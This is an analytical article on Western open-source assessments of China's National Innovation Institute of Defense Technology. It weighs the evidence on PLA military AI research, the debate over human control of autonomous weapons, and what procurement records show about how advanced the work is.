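# Western assessments of China's National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology and its military AI research

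## What the institute is and how outsiders came to know of it

The National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology (NIIDT, 国防科技创新研究院) is a Chinese military research institute that works on artificial intelligence, unmanned vehicles and other new technology with military uses. It belongs to the Academy of Military Sciences (AMS), the highest research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The PLA answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs.

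Foreign analysts have pieced together what they know of NIIDT from Chinese newspapers, job notices, patents, its researchers' stated affiliations, and a few conversations in Beijing. This kind of work, called open-source analysis, draws on published material and no secret intelligence. Much of the material concerns AMS or the PLA as a whole, so findings based on it may not apply to NIIDT, which is only one institute within AMS.

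### The 2017 merger

Joel Wuthnow, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, wrote an early account of how NIIDT became part of AMS. The account, *China's "New" Academy of Military Science*, appeared in January 2019 in China Brief, a periodical of the Jamestown Foundation, a research organization in Washington. AMS dates from 1958, and its main job has always been what Western militaries call doctrine, the internal guidelines for using forces, from small-unit tactics up to strategy. It also drafts China's defense white papers and publishes *Science of Military Strategy*, which foreign analysts read closely. It takes its tasks directly from the Central Military Commission.

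In 2017, in the second round of Xi's military reforms, AMS absorbed six institutes from the PLA's former general departments. One was NIIDT, and the others dealt with systems engineering, chemical defense, defense engineering, military law, and medicine. The United States later placed the medical institute under export restrictions. AMS grouped its existing theorists into two more institutes, one for the study of war and one for political work. The reorganization lowered AMS by one bureaucratic grade, but it still reported directly to the Commission. The Commission appointed Yang Xuejun, a lieutenant general with a doctorate in engineering, as president of AMS. Yang had previously run the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a separate PLA university in Changsha.

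The result was a very large organization. The Academy of Military Science (AMS)'s one-page description of itself, *军事科学院简介* (2021), lists 25 members of China's two national academies of science and engineering, six national key laboratories and more than 200 laboratories of military, provincial or ministerial rank. These figures cover all of AMS, including medicine and chemical defense, and do not show NIIDT's share.

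Two Chinese terms recur in writing about the merger. The first is intelligentization (智能化), the PLA's word for a stage of warfare in which AI becomes central, after the earlier stages of mechanization and informatization. In October 2018 Major General Ding Xiangrong, of the Central Military Commission's General Office, told a Beijing conference that China meant to narrow its gap with the most advanced militaries by exploiting a revolution in information and "intelligent" technology. PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, still uses the term, as in the title of its October article *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), which opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology forces changes in the way armies fight, often against their commanders' will. American analysts also use the term. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, present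 integration as the key to the PLA's intelligentization goals.

Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is China's policy of using civilian firms, universities and technology for military purposes, and military resources for civilian ones. PLA planners had long understood that military and civilian research ran in separate channels, so advances in one seldom led to equipment in the other. According to NDU Press (2019), the publisher of the US National Defense University, the central goal of Xi's wider reform of the defense industry is to move from absorbing technology to inventing it, which requires, among other things, closer civilian ties. AMS acted on the policy soon after the merger. Its systems engineering institute opened a joint center with an aerospace research academy, and AMS began work with Guangzhou University on robotics and "intelligent manufacturing". Wuthnow mentions no such partnership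 for NIIDT itself.

He does report a hiring program at AMS for young civilian experts with technical degrees, which brought in 120 researchers in 2017 and entered a second phase in mid-2018. But according to the South China Morning Post's *China enlists top scientists in mission to become military tech superpower*, which cites PLA Daily, AMS gathered 120 researchers from commands across the armed forces. More than 95 percent had doctorates, and AI-assisted unmanned vehicles and quantum technology were prominent among their specialties. There may have been two intakes of the same size, or a single intake that someone misdescribed. Recruiting 120 civilians would be a small success for military-civil fusion, while transferring 120 officers and military scientists would only show the PLA moving its own people around. Neither account gives the number who went to NIIDT, though the specialties the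 newspaper lists are close to the institute's fields.

### Whether the scientists and the doctrine writers talk to each other

Elsa Kania, another American analyst of the PLA, had suggested in 2018 that the new AMS could become an "incubator" of military technology. Wuthnow agreed, but thought the merger could matter more by putting the people who build new technology in contact with the people who write the rules for fighting with it. He pointed out that the six institutes had been doing innovative work before 2017 and would have continued without a merger, and that civilian experts could have found posts elsewhere in the PLA.

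Chinese military writers had wanted to bring theory and technology together for some time. In 2014 an AMS scholar, Zhao Xiaozhuo, praised the Prussian theorist Clausewitz for carrying Newtonian physics into military thought with the idea of a "center of gravity", and praised the US military for building technology into its doctrine. AMS's own record was poor by that standard. Its 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* had almost nothing on AI, robotics, big data or quantum technology. This was partly understandable, because some of the technology was new and its uses were unclear, but AMS's doctrine writers also had little or no contact with the PLA's scientists, let alone civilian ones. Xi told AMS in July 2017, and again in May 2018, to bring theory and technology together.

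By early 2019 Wuthnow saw little sign that it had done so. People at AMS had suggested to him that scholars still worked mostly within their own communities, at scattered sites in and outside Beijing. Official media reported more than 3,300 research tasks under way, over 100 "high-end" reports sent to higher authorities, a diesel fuel made from coal, and new computer simulations of joint campaigns, but few examples of institutes working together. His evidence is thin, since it consists of some private remarks and a lack of examples in the press. He was also writing about eighteen months after the merger, when few large organizations would have had much to show. He took the evidence as a reason for doubt but drew no firm conclusion. He wrote that technical progress might stay "confined to ivory towers" if the effort failed.

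He also told observers what to watch for:

- the institutes moving closer together geographically
- praiseworthy examples of cooperation in the media
- publications by teams of authors from different institutes

A new generation of the PLA's doctrinal regulations might supply further evidence, he added in a note, but those would probably be classified.

Later AMS documents mention cooperation and media praise but do not properly check these signs. The Academy of Military Science's *军事科学院2025年选拔招录硕士和博士研究生的通知* (2024) is a notice recruiting graduate students for one team, which builds systems for evaluating AI and finding software flaws. It mentions stable research cooperation with several "new-type" research entities. The phrase does not show whether these partners are other AMS institutes, nor does it indicate that they include the doctrine writers.

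A recruitment brochure from the systems engineering institute (Academy of Military Science, 2026) says that PLA Daily and state television had publicized the institute's work across fields, systems and disciplines. The brochure is self-promotion, and it describes breadth within a single institute, which could still have no dealings with the doctrine writers. Press praise is the weakest of the three signs because Wuthnow had already found that PLA media praised nearly everything AMS did. Co-authored papers would be harder to stage, and anyone with a bibliographic database could count them if they could tell the institutes apart.

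### The two Beijing centers

A much-used description of NIIDT itself, as distinct from AMS, comes from Gregory Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, published in February 2019 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Allen made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and met officials, company executives and leaders of military AI research organizations. The report says that NIIDT set up two research organizations in Beijing in early 2018: an Artificial Intelligence Research Center under Dai Huadong and an Unmanned Systems Research Center under Yan Ye. Each had more than 100 research staff and was growing rapidly.

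Allen judged that this made NIIDT's effort one of the largest and fastest-growing government AI research organizations in the world. Some private companies were larger. SenseTime, a Chinese computer vision company, had about 600 full-time researchers at the time, and NIIDT's two centers together had perhaps a third as many. DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, had around 700 staff of all kinds and spent more than $400 million a year. Head counts are a poor guide to NIIDT's spending, since Chinese-trained specialists earned far less than Western ones, and Allen did not try to estimate the AI center's budget.

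According to the report, the AI center's staff did basic research in machine learning for robots, networking for swarms, wireless communications and cybersecurity, all of which have civilian and military uses. Allen thought it "likely" that the center also did classified work for the military and the intelligence services, which is a reasonable guess about a military laboratory. He cites no document for this or for the staff numbers. Some of the people he met spoke anonymously, so a reader cannot tell whether the figures came from NIIDT's leaders, somebody else in Beijing or a published source.

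This description dates from the turn of 2019. The institute's staff and centers may have changed since then, and a unit that was "rapidly growing" may now be several times larger or may have stopped growing years ago. Public Chinese sources offer little updated information. In July 2026 the military's newspaper published a long interview with Zhang Shuangxi, an AI researcher. The interview, *走好中国特色人工智能创新发展之路* (李, 李 and 程, 2026), identifies him only as a researcher at "a certain institute" (某院) of AMS, which may be NIIDT or one of its sister institutes. Zhang rates China as level with the world's leaders in AI and ahead in some areas, and he describes systems that can sense, decide and act in a closed loop. Because his institute is unnamed, the interview is evidence of little beyond what AMS is willing to have its scientists say in public.

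### Whose institute it is, and how many there are

Allen's report mistakenly calls NIIDT a subsidiary of NUDT, the university in Changsha. Wuthnow, writing a month earlier, lists NIIDT among the institutes merged into AMS, and Kania also places it there.

NIIDT belongs to the Academy of Military Science (AMS), and Allen was wrong on this point. The best evidence is how the institute and its staff identify themselves. *Ruihao Li*, a researcher's profile on a scientific publisher's website, lists his employer as the "National Academy of Defense Technology Innovation" of AMS. The institute's patent applications also carry the academy's name. *china defence universities*, a dataset from Luxembourg's computer security center, CIRCL, likewise describes AMS as pursuing unmanned systems, AI, biotechnology and quantum technology through the institute.

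The mistake is easy to understand. Allen himself records in a note that Dai Huadong, who ran the AI center, was also a professor at NUDT's College of Computer Science. The president of AMS had also come from NUDT. The Chinese names of the institute and NUDT begin with the same four characters, 国防科技, "national defense science and technology". An outsider who met Dai and saw both names on a business card could well have concluded that the institute belonged to NUDT. An analyst who repeats the mistake will credit a university with a military academy's research and miss the link to doctrine that made the 2017 merger interesting.

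English translations of the institute's name also cause confusion. The ending of the Chinese name, 研究院, can become "institute", "research institute" or "academy". 科技 means "science and technology", but many translators write only "technology". In Chinese, "national" is part of "national defense", but translators often move it to the front, as in "National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology". Wuthnow writes "National Defense S&T Innovation Institute", and CIRCL spells out "science and technology". Li's "National Academy" could be mistaken for the name of a body of the same rank as AMS.

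Databases record these variants as separate organizations. GoodIP's *NATIONAL DEFENSE SCIENCE AND TECH INNOVATION INSTITUTE*, a page on a commercial patent site, lists 198 applications from an institute of that name under AMS. On the same site, GoodIP's *INSTITUTE OF NATIONAL DEFENSE TECH INNOVATION* lists 22 more from what looks like a different applicant, also under AMS. Both names are ordinary renderings of 国防科技创新研究院, and both lists begin with a patent published in 2019, so the site has almost certainly counted one institute twice. It also assigns the two entries different competitors, including a numbered PLA unit and an AI research institute of the computer maker Inspur for the first, and a naval aviation university and the self-driving car company WeRide for the second.

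Someone who searched only for the second name would find about a tenth of the combined total and might take NIIDT for a minor institute. A search that turned up both names might lead to a report that AMS runs two innovation institutes with different specialties. Wuthnow recommended counting co-authored papers to test the merger, but the same confusion would make that count unreliable, because two NIIDT colleagues who translated the institute's name differently would appear to be collaborating across institutes. Searching for the Chinese name is safer.

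## Elsa Kania's reading of Chinese military writing and the question of autonomy

Elsa Kania bases her assessments on what Chinese officers, officials and engineers publish in Chinese. She reads Mandarin and had worked at the US Defense Department. From 2016 she studied how the PLA meant to use AI in war and how many decisions its commanders would leave to machines.

Her best-known work is *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017), a long report that CNAS published in November 2017. It draws on Chinese news reports, government plans, patents, technical papers and articles by civilian and military scholars, as well as some conversations with PLA academics. Kania does not formally rank these sources, but her handling of them implies a ranking. Xi's speeches and the national AI plan of July 2017 come first, followed by the departments and senior officers of the Central Military Commission, such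 as Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran its Science and Technology Commission. She also gives weight to texts from AMS because of its role in doctrine. She gives less weight to articles by individual officers and is wary of arms makers' claims about their own products. When she has found only one mention of something, such as a Commission expert group on unmanned systems, she says so.

The most authoritative texts are often the least informative. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, pointed out in a later study that high-level plans are poor indicators of AI development in practice. Engineers' papers contain more detail, but they do not commit the PLA to anything. Kania used both kinds of text and acknowledged the limits of both. Earlier in the same year, in *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*,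 her testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, Kania (2017) described the information on new unmanned systems as limited and "often dubious". She thought some programs had probably left no public trace.

Nearly everything in the CNAS report concerns the PLA as a whole, the arms industry or the universities. Its appendix of research bodies includes several laboratories at NUDT but not NIIDT, which had joined AMS only that year. The report mentions AMS mainly as a publisher of doctrine. Kania also cautioned that "the PLA" in her text did not represent a single opinion, since the PLA had no official AI strategy and its technical officers probably disagreed with its commanders.

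### The "singularity" on the battlefield

The "singularity" in Kania's title is the point at which combat moves too fast for people to think. This is narrower than the word's usual meaning in writing about AI, a hypothetical time when machine intelligence rapidly surpasses human intelligence. Kania took the idea from Chinese military writers. In her summary, she attributes it to "certain PLA thinkers" and cites one article in the note, by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College, which is not part of AMS. The article appeared on the PLA's news site on March 18, 2016, three days after DeepMind's program AlphaGo finished its match against Lee Sedol, a champion at the board game Go. AlphaGo's victory impressed the PLA so much that it held high-level seminars on the subject.

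The reasoning starts from the "OODA loop", the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the American colonel John Boyd described. The side that completes the cycle faster gains the initiative. If AI cuts the enemy's cycle from minutes to seconds, a commander who insists on approving every shot will always be late. Commanders will therefore have to move from being "in the loop", where a person approves each action, to being "on the loop", where a person supervises and keeps final authority but takes no part in individual decisions. Machines would then do most of the fighting while people planned and commanded.

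Kania went further and suggested that the PLA might be less reluctant than the US military to take people out of the loop altogether. She based this partly on an observation in her March 2017 article, *The Next U.S.-China Arms Race*, that the American worry about keeping a human in the loop seemed less common in PLA writing. That difference is hard to interpret, because PLA officers may not have cared about the issue, may have discussed it in private, or may not have got round to it yet, since most of the writing was less than two years old. The Chinese texts that describe the singularity also still leave a person on the loop.

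If combat does move faster than people can think, a supervisor cannot tell in time whether to step in, and so has final authority in name only. Kania saw the same difficulty in American policy. She asked whether a person is really in the loop when choosing a target from intelligence that a machine has already sorted.

She also looked at how the PLA commands its forces, where the evidence is mixed. Senior PLA officers tend to distrust their subordinates and to bypass the chain of command to direct small units themselves, so they might prefer machines to junior officers. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, had predicted that authoritarian governments would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". But leaders who are unwilling to delegate to junior officers may also be unwilling to delegate to software. The Party has its own reasons for caution, as the Chinese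 company Tencent had recently shut down two chatbots after they generated criticism of the Party as corrupt and incompetent. In the body of the report, Kania concluded, much more mildly than the title suggests, that an early move to full autonomy was unlikely.

Another difficulty is that a PLA article may be a summary of American plans. Kania found that PLA writers had taken the distinction between "in" and "on" the loop, and much of their language about humans and machines working together, from US sources. They also studied Deep Green, a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that tried to predict how a battle would develop and offer the commander options. In *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, Noon left open whether China was close to a military revolution or was "stumbling along" in parallel with earlier US ambitions.

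Some of the report's evidence is more concrete, though it concerns two projects that did not belong to NIIDT. A team at NUDT under Liu Zhong had been developing planning software for commanders since 2006, and by December 2015 had reportedly supplied a system to some units. In June 2017 a state electronics company flew a swarm of 119 small fixed-wing drones, up from 67 the previous November. But Kania could not tell how much AI the command system contained, and media coverage of the swarms used computer animation to show one destroying a missile launcher.

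Kania also ran a website called Battlefield Singularity, where she published a post about AMS in May 2018, separate from the CNAS report. A footnote that cites "Battlefield Singularity" for the reorganized AMS probably refers to the website, since the report came out only months after the merger and barely discusses it.

### What Kania changed after 2017

In April 2019 Kania wrote about war-gaming for China Brief. *Learning Without Fighting* begins with the PLA's lack of recent combat experience, which many observers regard as a serious weakness. China last fought a war in 1979, against Vietnam. War games offer a substitute, and AI had begun to play them. At a national final in September 2017, which Kania had described in her CNAS report, a program called CASIA-Prophet beat teams of human players seven games to one. The result shows that a program could win under the rules of that game, but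 a real enemy can do things the game's designers never thought of.

Two months later, Kania (2019) testified to the congressional commission again, this time describing NIIDT and its place in AMS. She also found insufficient evidence that the PLA would take humans out of the loop entirely. Her sources included an October 2018 PLA Daily commentary, which she called "seemingly authoritative", that presented human-machine cooperation as the typical style of intelligentized operations. Her finding on human control concerns the PLA in general and does not establish what NIIDT's engineers were building, since an institute may develop systems that commanders later decide not to use, or to use only under close supervision.

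By 2020 Kania was writing more about weapons than ideas. *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania 2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution, starts from the PLA's dictionary, which in 2011 defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. She found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met this definition, though several came close. The army had reportedly converted old tanks to run by remote control or with some autonomy, and the navy had tested underwater gliders. An observer cannot tell remote control from autonomy by watching, because the same drone can fly either way. The paper's nearest link to NIIDT is a center in Tianjin, set up in partnership with AMS, that worked on autonomy and on coordinating unmanned systems such as undersea drones.

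In 2017 Kania found only limited discussion of law and ethics in PLA writing. In 2020 she found it "encouraging" that Chinese military scientists had started to debate safety, law and ethics, although the PLA had published no policy on how it tests such weapons. It is unclear how much of this reflected a change in the PLA and how much came from her having more to read. She had moved from suggesting that the PLA might accept machines acting alone to saying that the evidence did not show that it would.

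A 2021 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* placed Kania's findings within academic research on how armed forces innovate. She then returned to training with McCaslin in *Learning Warfare from the Laboratory*, which examined war-game competitions and exercises in which a PLA unit plays the enemy for what they reveal about the PLA's ability to learn. Exercises have an advantage over articles as evidence because troops have to carry them out.

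### Larger samples of the same kind of text

Kania chose her texts by judgment, so a critic could say that she picked the striking ones. CSET researcher Sam Bresnick instead used a fixed sample for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). He searched China's main database of academic journals by keyword and read in full the 130 articles from 2020 to 2022 that dealt with military AI. He then logged the complaints and recommendations in the 59 that discussed obstacles.

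The writers were hopeful about AI in general but much less so about the AI China had. Most thought the United States was ahead. Writers at a Tsinghua University laboratory said that China's military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other military powers, which Bresnick thought was perhaps an overstatement. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that people still recorded some military data on paper and seldom digitized it, so other parts of the military could not use it to train their systems. Others pointed out that China had no recent combat to learn from and that its exercises were too small and easy to replace it. This weakens the case for war-gaming as a substitute for experience, because a system trained only on exercises may behave differently in a war.

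Bresnick also found complaints about sensors, communications, cybersecurity, and weak standards and testing. Many writers did not trust the AI itself because they worried that nobody could explain its decisions, that an enemy could fool it with doctored inputs, and that it could not tell soldiers from civilians. Some feared that it would fire on its own side or start a war by mistake.

The writers may have had reasons to exaggerate such complaints, although Bresnick fairly argued that they had little reason to mislead foreigners because they were writing for Chinese colleagues. The gloomiest account of Chinese sensors came from the vice chairman of a sensor industry association, who went on to ask for government support for sensor companies. Bresnick also counted a recommendation to develop a technology as a sign that the PLA was weak in it, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a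 career. But researchers everywhere recommend more research, even in fields where their country leads.

The larger objection, which applies to Kania as well, is that an article shows what its author thinks or may print, and the PLA's actual equipment could be better or worse than that. Bresnick himself acknowledged that civilian authors may know little about secret programs, that PLA authors may not have permission to discuss them, and that censorship may have removed the frankest articles. He did not claim that the writers had any influence. Only 20 of the 59 articles came from people at PLA bodies, while 16 came from the defense industry and 12 from civilian universities. He did not break the figures down by institute, so his findings describe Chinese defense experts broadly and cannot show whether NIIDT had the same problems.

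Wang and colleagues, at the American research organization RAND, covered a later period and a more military set of journals. They read more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 journals with PLA ties, along with officers' statements and news reports, and compared the PLA's discussion of AI with evidence of its use. The two roughly matched in logistics, where army, navy and air force units reported using AI to manage warehouses. The researchers found no concrete applications of AI to speed up battlefield decisions or help machines work together, only conceptual discussion in PLA publications. These are the abilities that would bring about the singularity Chen had described eight or nine years earlier.

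The lack of evidence does not mean the weapons don't exist, since armies publicize warehouses more readily than targeting systems. There are also signs of progress outside the journals. In January 2026, state television showed NUDT researchers testing software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones, which fly in formation and divide up tasks such as reconnaissance. One person cannot steer 200 drones individually, so the operator is on the loop at best. But the test was filmed for television and no enemy was jamming the signals, so the conditions were far from those of combat.

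Both studies found that PLA researchers lacked enough realistic data to train on, a shortage that persisted four years after Bresnick's earliest articles. They differ on escalation, the danger that AI could start a war or make one worse. Most of the scholars Bresnick cited worried about it, while Wang and colleagues found little attention to it or to AI slipping out of human control. Bresnick's civilian authors may have supplied much of the worry, or such concerns may have become harder to publish by 2024. PLA-linked writers who did raise the risk could attribute it to other countries, as NUDT researchers did when they warned that autonomous weapons would make a "hegemonic country" readier to intervene in other regions.

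### The dispute over human control

Some of the strongest evidence that China wants weapons that fight without people comes from arms sellers. In his 2019 report for CNAS, Allen quotes Zeng Yi, a senior executive at the state arms maker NORINCO, who told a Beijing security forum in October 2018 that future battlegrounds would have "no people fighting". Zeng expected lethal autonomous weapons to be commonplace by 2025. Allen treated the speech as a serious sign of where China's arms industry was heading. It is weaker evidence about the PLA, which was Zeng's customer, and no evidence about NIIDT. The forecast was also too bold. Wang and colleagues noted that people still flew most drones by hand in Ukraine, where armies had the strongest reasons to automate.

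China's diplomats took a different line. In April 2018, at United Nations talks, they said that China wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Allen drew attention to how narrowly they defined these, and Kania later went through the definition in detail. A weapon had to have five features:

- it is lethal
- no human intervenes or exercises control at any stage of its task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
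- it kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets
- it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect

Hardly any army would want such a weapon, and one that kills indiscriminately would already break the laws of war. The Pentagon's definition is much wider, covering any weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once switched on. Unlike the Chinese definition, it includes a drone that searches for and attacks enemy radars without its operator's approval, even if the operator can recall it. China could therefore support its proposed ban and keep building such drones without contradicting itself. Kania complained that the ban would forbid almost nothing that anyone was making, while letting China side with the campaign against these weapons. She added that the other major powers were no more willing to restrict their own weapons.

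A similar argument followed in 2024, when He Lei, a former deputy head of AMS, called for international limits on AI in war. Sunny Cheung, an analyst at Jamestown, contrasted his call with the PLA's use of AI, some of it Western, to strengthen its own forces. The contrast is a reason to doubt that China would accept limits that put it at a disadvantage. It does not show that He Lei was insincere, because a country can want a rule that binds everyone and still decline to limit itself when others do not. Showing a contradiction would require evidence that AMS was building the particular weapons He Lei wanted to restrict.

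The misgivings Bresnick found suggest that Chinese experts are not indifferent to human control. Some of those he studied worried that people might lose control of AI systems, and at least one called for caution in using them at all. Yet most still wanted the PLA to develop the technology, because they saw it as the best chance of beating a stronger enemy. CSET's research on contracts, which Bresnick cites, shows that the PLA has bought AI for target recognition, which can either advise a person or replace one.

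The two governments have discussed the danger directly. In testimony published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Allen recalled giving a presentation on how to avoid unintended attacks and escalation involving military AI when he represented the Pentagon at talks with the PLA in 2021. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. "Involved" could describe an officer who approves every strike or one who watches 200 drones on a screen, and neither government could tell which by looking at a weapon from the outside.

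## What contracts and published models show about how advanced the work is

Procurement records show what the PLA does about AI better than journal articles do, because they concern things it is prepared to pay for. The PLA publishes many of them so that companies can bid. CSET has based three studies on these records. All three cover the PLA as a whole, and the earliest also covers state arms makers. None links a purchase to NIIDT. The institute has instead been linked to ChatBIT, a chatbot that Chinese researchers built on an American model.

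### How CSET counted AI contracts

In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) started with 66,207 records that PLA units and state-owned arms companies published between March 30 and December 1, 2020. These ranged from price inquiries and calls for bids to announcements of winning bidders. They kept the 21,086 announcements of equipment contracts. About 13 percent of those were confidential or secret and gave few details. The other 18,354 were public and could include the buyer, the budget and the winner.

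The researchers then searched the names of the public contracts for 14 keywords, including the Chinese for "intelligent", "unmanned", "algorithm" and "learning". They got 523 matches, but many had nothing to do with AI. "Learning" also matched contracts for military education, for example, and "automatic" matched contracts for drilling equipment. They checked the matches by hand and removed 180, leaving 343.

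The study's best-known figure is that 1.9 percent of public PLA equipment awards, or 343 of 18,354, were related to AI or autonomy. These awards are a better base than the 66,000 records cited in the summary, which also include inquiries, cancellations and calls for bids and would put the share at 0.5 percent. One of the researchers, writing in Breaking Defense (2021), gave the sample as 21,000 equipment contracts. That total would put the share at 1.6 percent, but it includes classified awards that the keyword search did not cover.

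The term "PLA contracts" is also loose, because the PLA's five service branches awarded only 3,726 of the 18,354 contracts. Arms companies, regional commands and research bodies awarded the rest. AI made up 5 percent of the service branches' contracts and about 1 percent of the others. The overall AI share therefore depends heavily on how many arms-company purchases are in the sample.

The researchers then sorted the contracts by use. They counted 121 for vehicles, mostly drones, 63 for intelligence and surveillance, 38 for maintenance and logistics, 29 for information and electronic warfare, 22 for training and simulation, 15 for command and control, and 14 for target recognition. The remaining 41 fit none of these categories. As a check, the researchers also had Elicit, an AI research assistant, label the contracts. Its labels matched theirs half the time, and 62 percent of the time after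 they had revised some of their own. Many notices contained little beyond a vague title, so small differences between the category counts are not meaningful.

The count probably includes some equipment that uses little or no AI and misses some major AI projects. The researchers included off-the-shelf drones, weather monitoring and "intelligent" power distribution, and they could not tell how much machine learning most of the "intelligent" vehicles used. The cheapest item was a $1,300 alarm with sound and lights. About a quarter of the original records were confidential or secret, but none were top secret. Fedasiuk and colleagues thought the PLA had likely classified its most expensive AI projects, so a public sample like this will overrepresent minor equipment relative to major weapons.

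### The $1.6 billion estimate and target recognition

The study also estimated that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The researchers calculated this from China's official defense budget of $209 billion, not by adding up contracts. They assumed that 41 percent of the budget went on equipment, as in 2017, and multiplied the resulting $86 billion by 1.9 percent.

The calculation assumes that AI's share of spending equals its share of contracts. The 205 AI contracts with a stated price totaled $49 million over eight months, or about $240,000 each. If the other 138 cost the same on average and buying continued at that pace all year, the total would be roughly $120 million. That is less than a tenth of the estimate, and the sample does not show the rest of the spending.

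CSET calls the $1.6 billion a floor because secret programs and research would add to it. That is plausible, but the actual figure could still be lower, because AI contracts may be smaller than other equipment contracts, which would put their share of the money below 1.9 percent. The claim that China spends about as much on military AI as the United States is even less certain because the two countries define and count AI differently, as the researchers acknowledged. Comparing spending also does not measure what either country got for the money.

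The 14 contracts included target-recognition software for unmanned vehicles and a database of typical targets at sea. Some suppliers were universities and state institutes still at an early stage of the work. In papers, PLA units and defense engineers reported recognizing targets with more than 80 percent accuracy using well-known image-detection methods, but many of their programs were trained on overhead images of stationary objects. An error rate approaching one in five would be dangerous in a weapon that fires by itself, though it might be tolerable if an operator checks the results.

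Fedasiuk and colleagues concluded that China's military and arms industry were developing essential components of lethal autonomous weapons and "may yet" build weapons that find and attack people unaided. This is a fair reading only with the qualifier "may yet". They singled out a laboratory at NUDT and the Shenyang Institute of Automation, which belongs to the civilian Chinese Academy of Sciences, but did not mention NIIDT.

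### Whether AMS or NIIDT appears as a buyer

AMS awarded 34 of the 343 contracts, making it the fifth-largest buyer, ahead of the air force with 10. One contract was for software to simulate "intelligent satellites" and another was for a platform that tests computer code automatically, both the sort of tools a research organization would buy. The study does not break down the 34 contracts by institute, so NIIDT may account for most of them or none.

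The answer might still be in the 2020 records. CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* contains all 343 notices, 232 of which specify an end user. Anyone can search them for 国防科技创新研究院, though a notice that names only AMS would not settle the question.

CSET's two later studies are less useful here. One is about suppliers, and the other does not name any purchasing unit or cite individual documents, because the documents are sensitive and no longer online. Outsiders therefore cannot check its examples without asking CSET.

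Even a complete list of NIIDT's purchases would be a poor measure of its research, because contracts record what an organization gets from others. If Allen's figures from 2019 are right, NIIDT had more than 200 researchers in its two Beijing centers. What they build themselves does not have to appear in a tender.

### Requests and purchases

A request for proposals shows that a unit wanted something enough to describe it and set money aside. A contract award shows that the buyer chose a supplier and agreed to pay. Neither shows that the supplier delivered, that the product worked or that soldiers used it. CSET's two recent studies both cover 2023 and 2024, one from the buyers' side and the other from the suppliers'.

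McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 AI-related award notices. They found 1,560 winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least twice. Nearly three-quarters of these were "nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership. Such companies won 764 contracts, more than state-owned enterprises or research institutions did.

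Nontraditional vendors won more contracts than state-owned enterprises, which makes military-civil fusion look like a success, but the old arms conglomerates still look dominant by contract value. State-owned enterprises won $243 million in contracts with stated values, against $101 million for the nontraditional vendors, and their average contract was more than four times as large. McFaul and colleagues reported both results and said that their sample could not represent all PLA purchasing.

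The study also found that AI purchases were growing. The number of notices for May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20 percent, not the 16 percent given in the study. Their value rose by 12.5 percent. Some of the growth may come from a fashion for labeling projects as AI, because the definition of "AI-related" was broad enough to include data collection and processing.

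Sichuan Tengden, a nontraditional vendor founded in 2016, sold the PLA Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone, the TB-001, which the force has flown on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. Those flights show that the aircraft works, which a contract award notice cannot do, but they do not show how much of the flying is autonomous.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 PLA requests and concentrates on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting. PLA units wanted software to pick out submarines from sonar data and to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances above 200 miles. One request was for a deepfake system with a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Another was for a tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people, possibly the PLA's own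 personnel.

Most of the requests had small budgets, and the deadlines were often three to six months. The researchers took this as a sign of experiments and prototypes, and suggested that the PLA may have low expectations of any single project. That seems right for many of the requests, but a short deadline can also mean that the buyer wants an existing commercial product or has to spend its budget before the year ends. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems.

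The 2,857 awards equal about a third of the 9,000 requests, but this does not mean that the PLA gets a third of what it asks for. The requests include early statements of intent and calls for price quotations as well as formal tenders, so one project may appear more than once. The award data is missing a batch from early 2023, and nobody has matched the two sets project by project.

Probasco and colleagues write that the requests "do not reveal whether the proposals produced workable solutions that were adopted". They also say they have no information on how well the systems perform in tests or in the field.

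### Is the strategy working?

In March 2026, a month after their study of requests came out, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul published *China's AI Arsenal* in *Foreign Affairs*, with the subtitle "The PLA's Tech Strategy Is Working". They say that state media may oversell new unmanned vehicles but that their own analysis shows the PLA "is delivering".

The article's examples do not support the word. It says the PLA "is developing" swarms of drones that can coordinate an attack, and is asking manufacturers and researchers for robotic dogs and humanoid robots. The swarms are therefore still in development, and the robots are only a request. The article also says the PLA displayed underwater drones and jets designed to fly alongside piloted aircraft at a parade in September 2025. The display shows that these vehicles exist, but not that their software would work against an enemy.

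Magazine editors often write the subtitles, so the authors may not have chosen theirs. Further down, *China's AI Arsenal* is more careful. It says that the PLA lacks combat experience and the resulting data, and that using drones well in battle is much harder than building them. Its best argument is that an army that tries many cheap things quickly will learn what works, even if a lot of them fail. This could well be true of the PLA, but only if somebody tests the prototypes honestly and drops the bad ones, and procurement records do not show whether anyone does.

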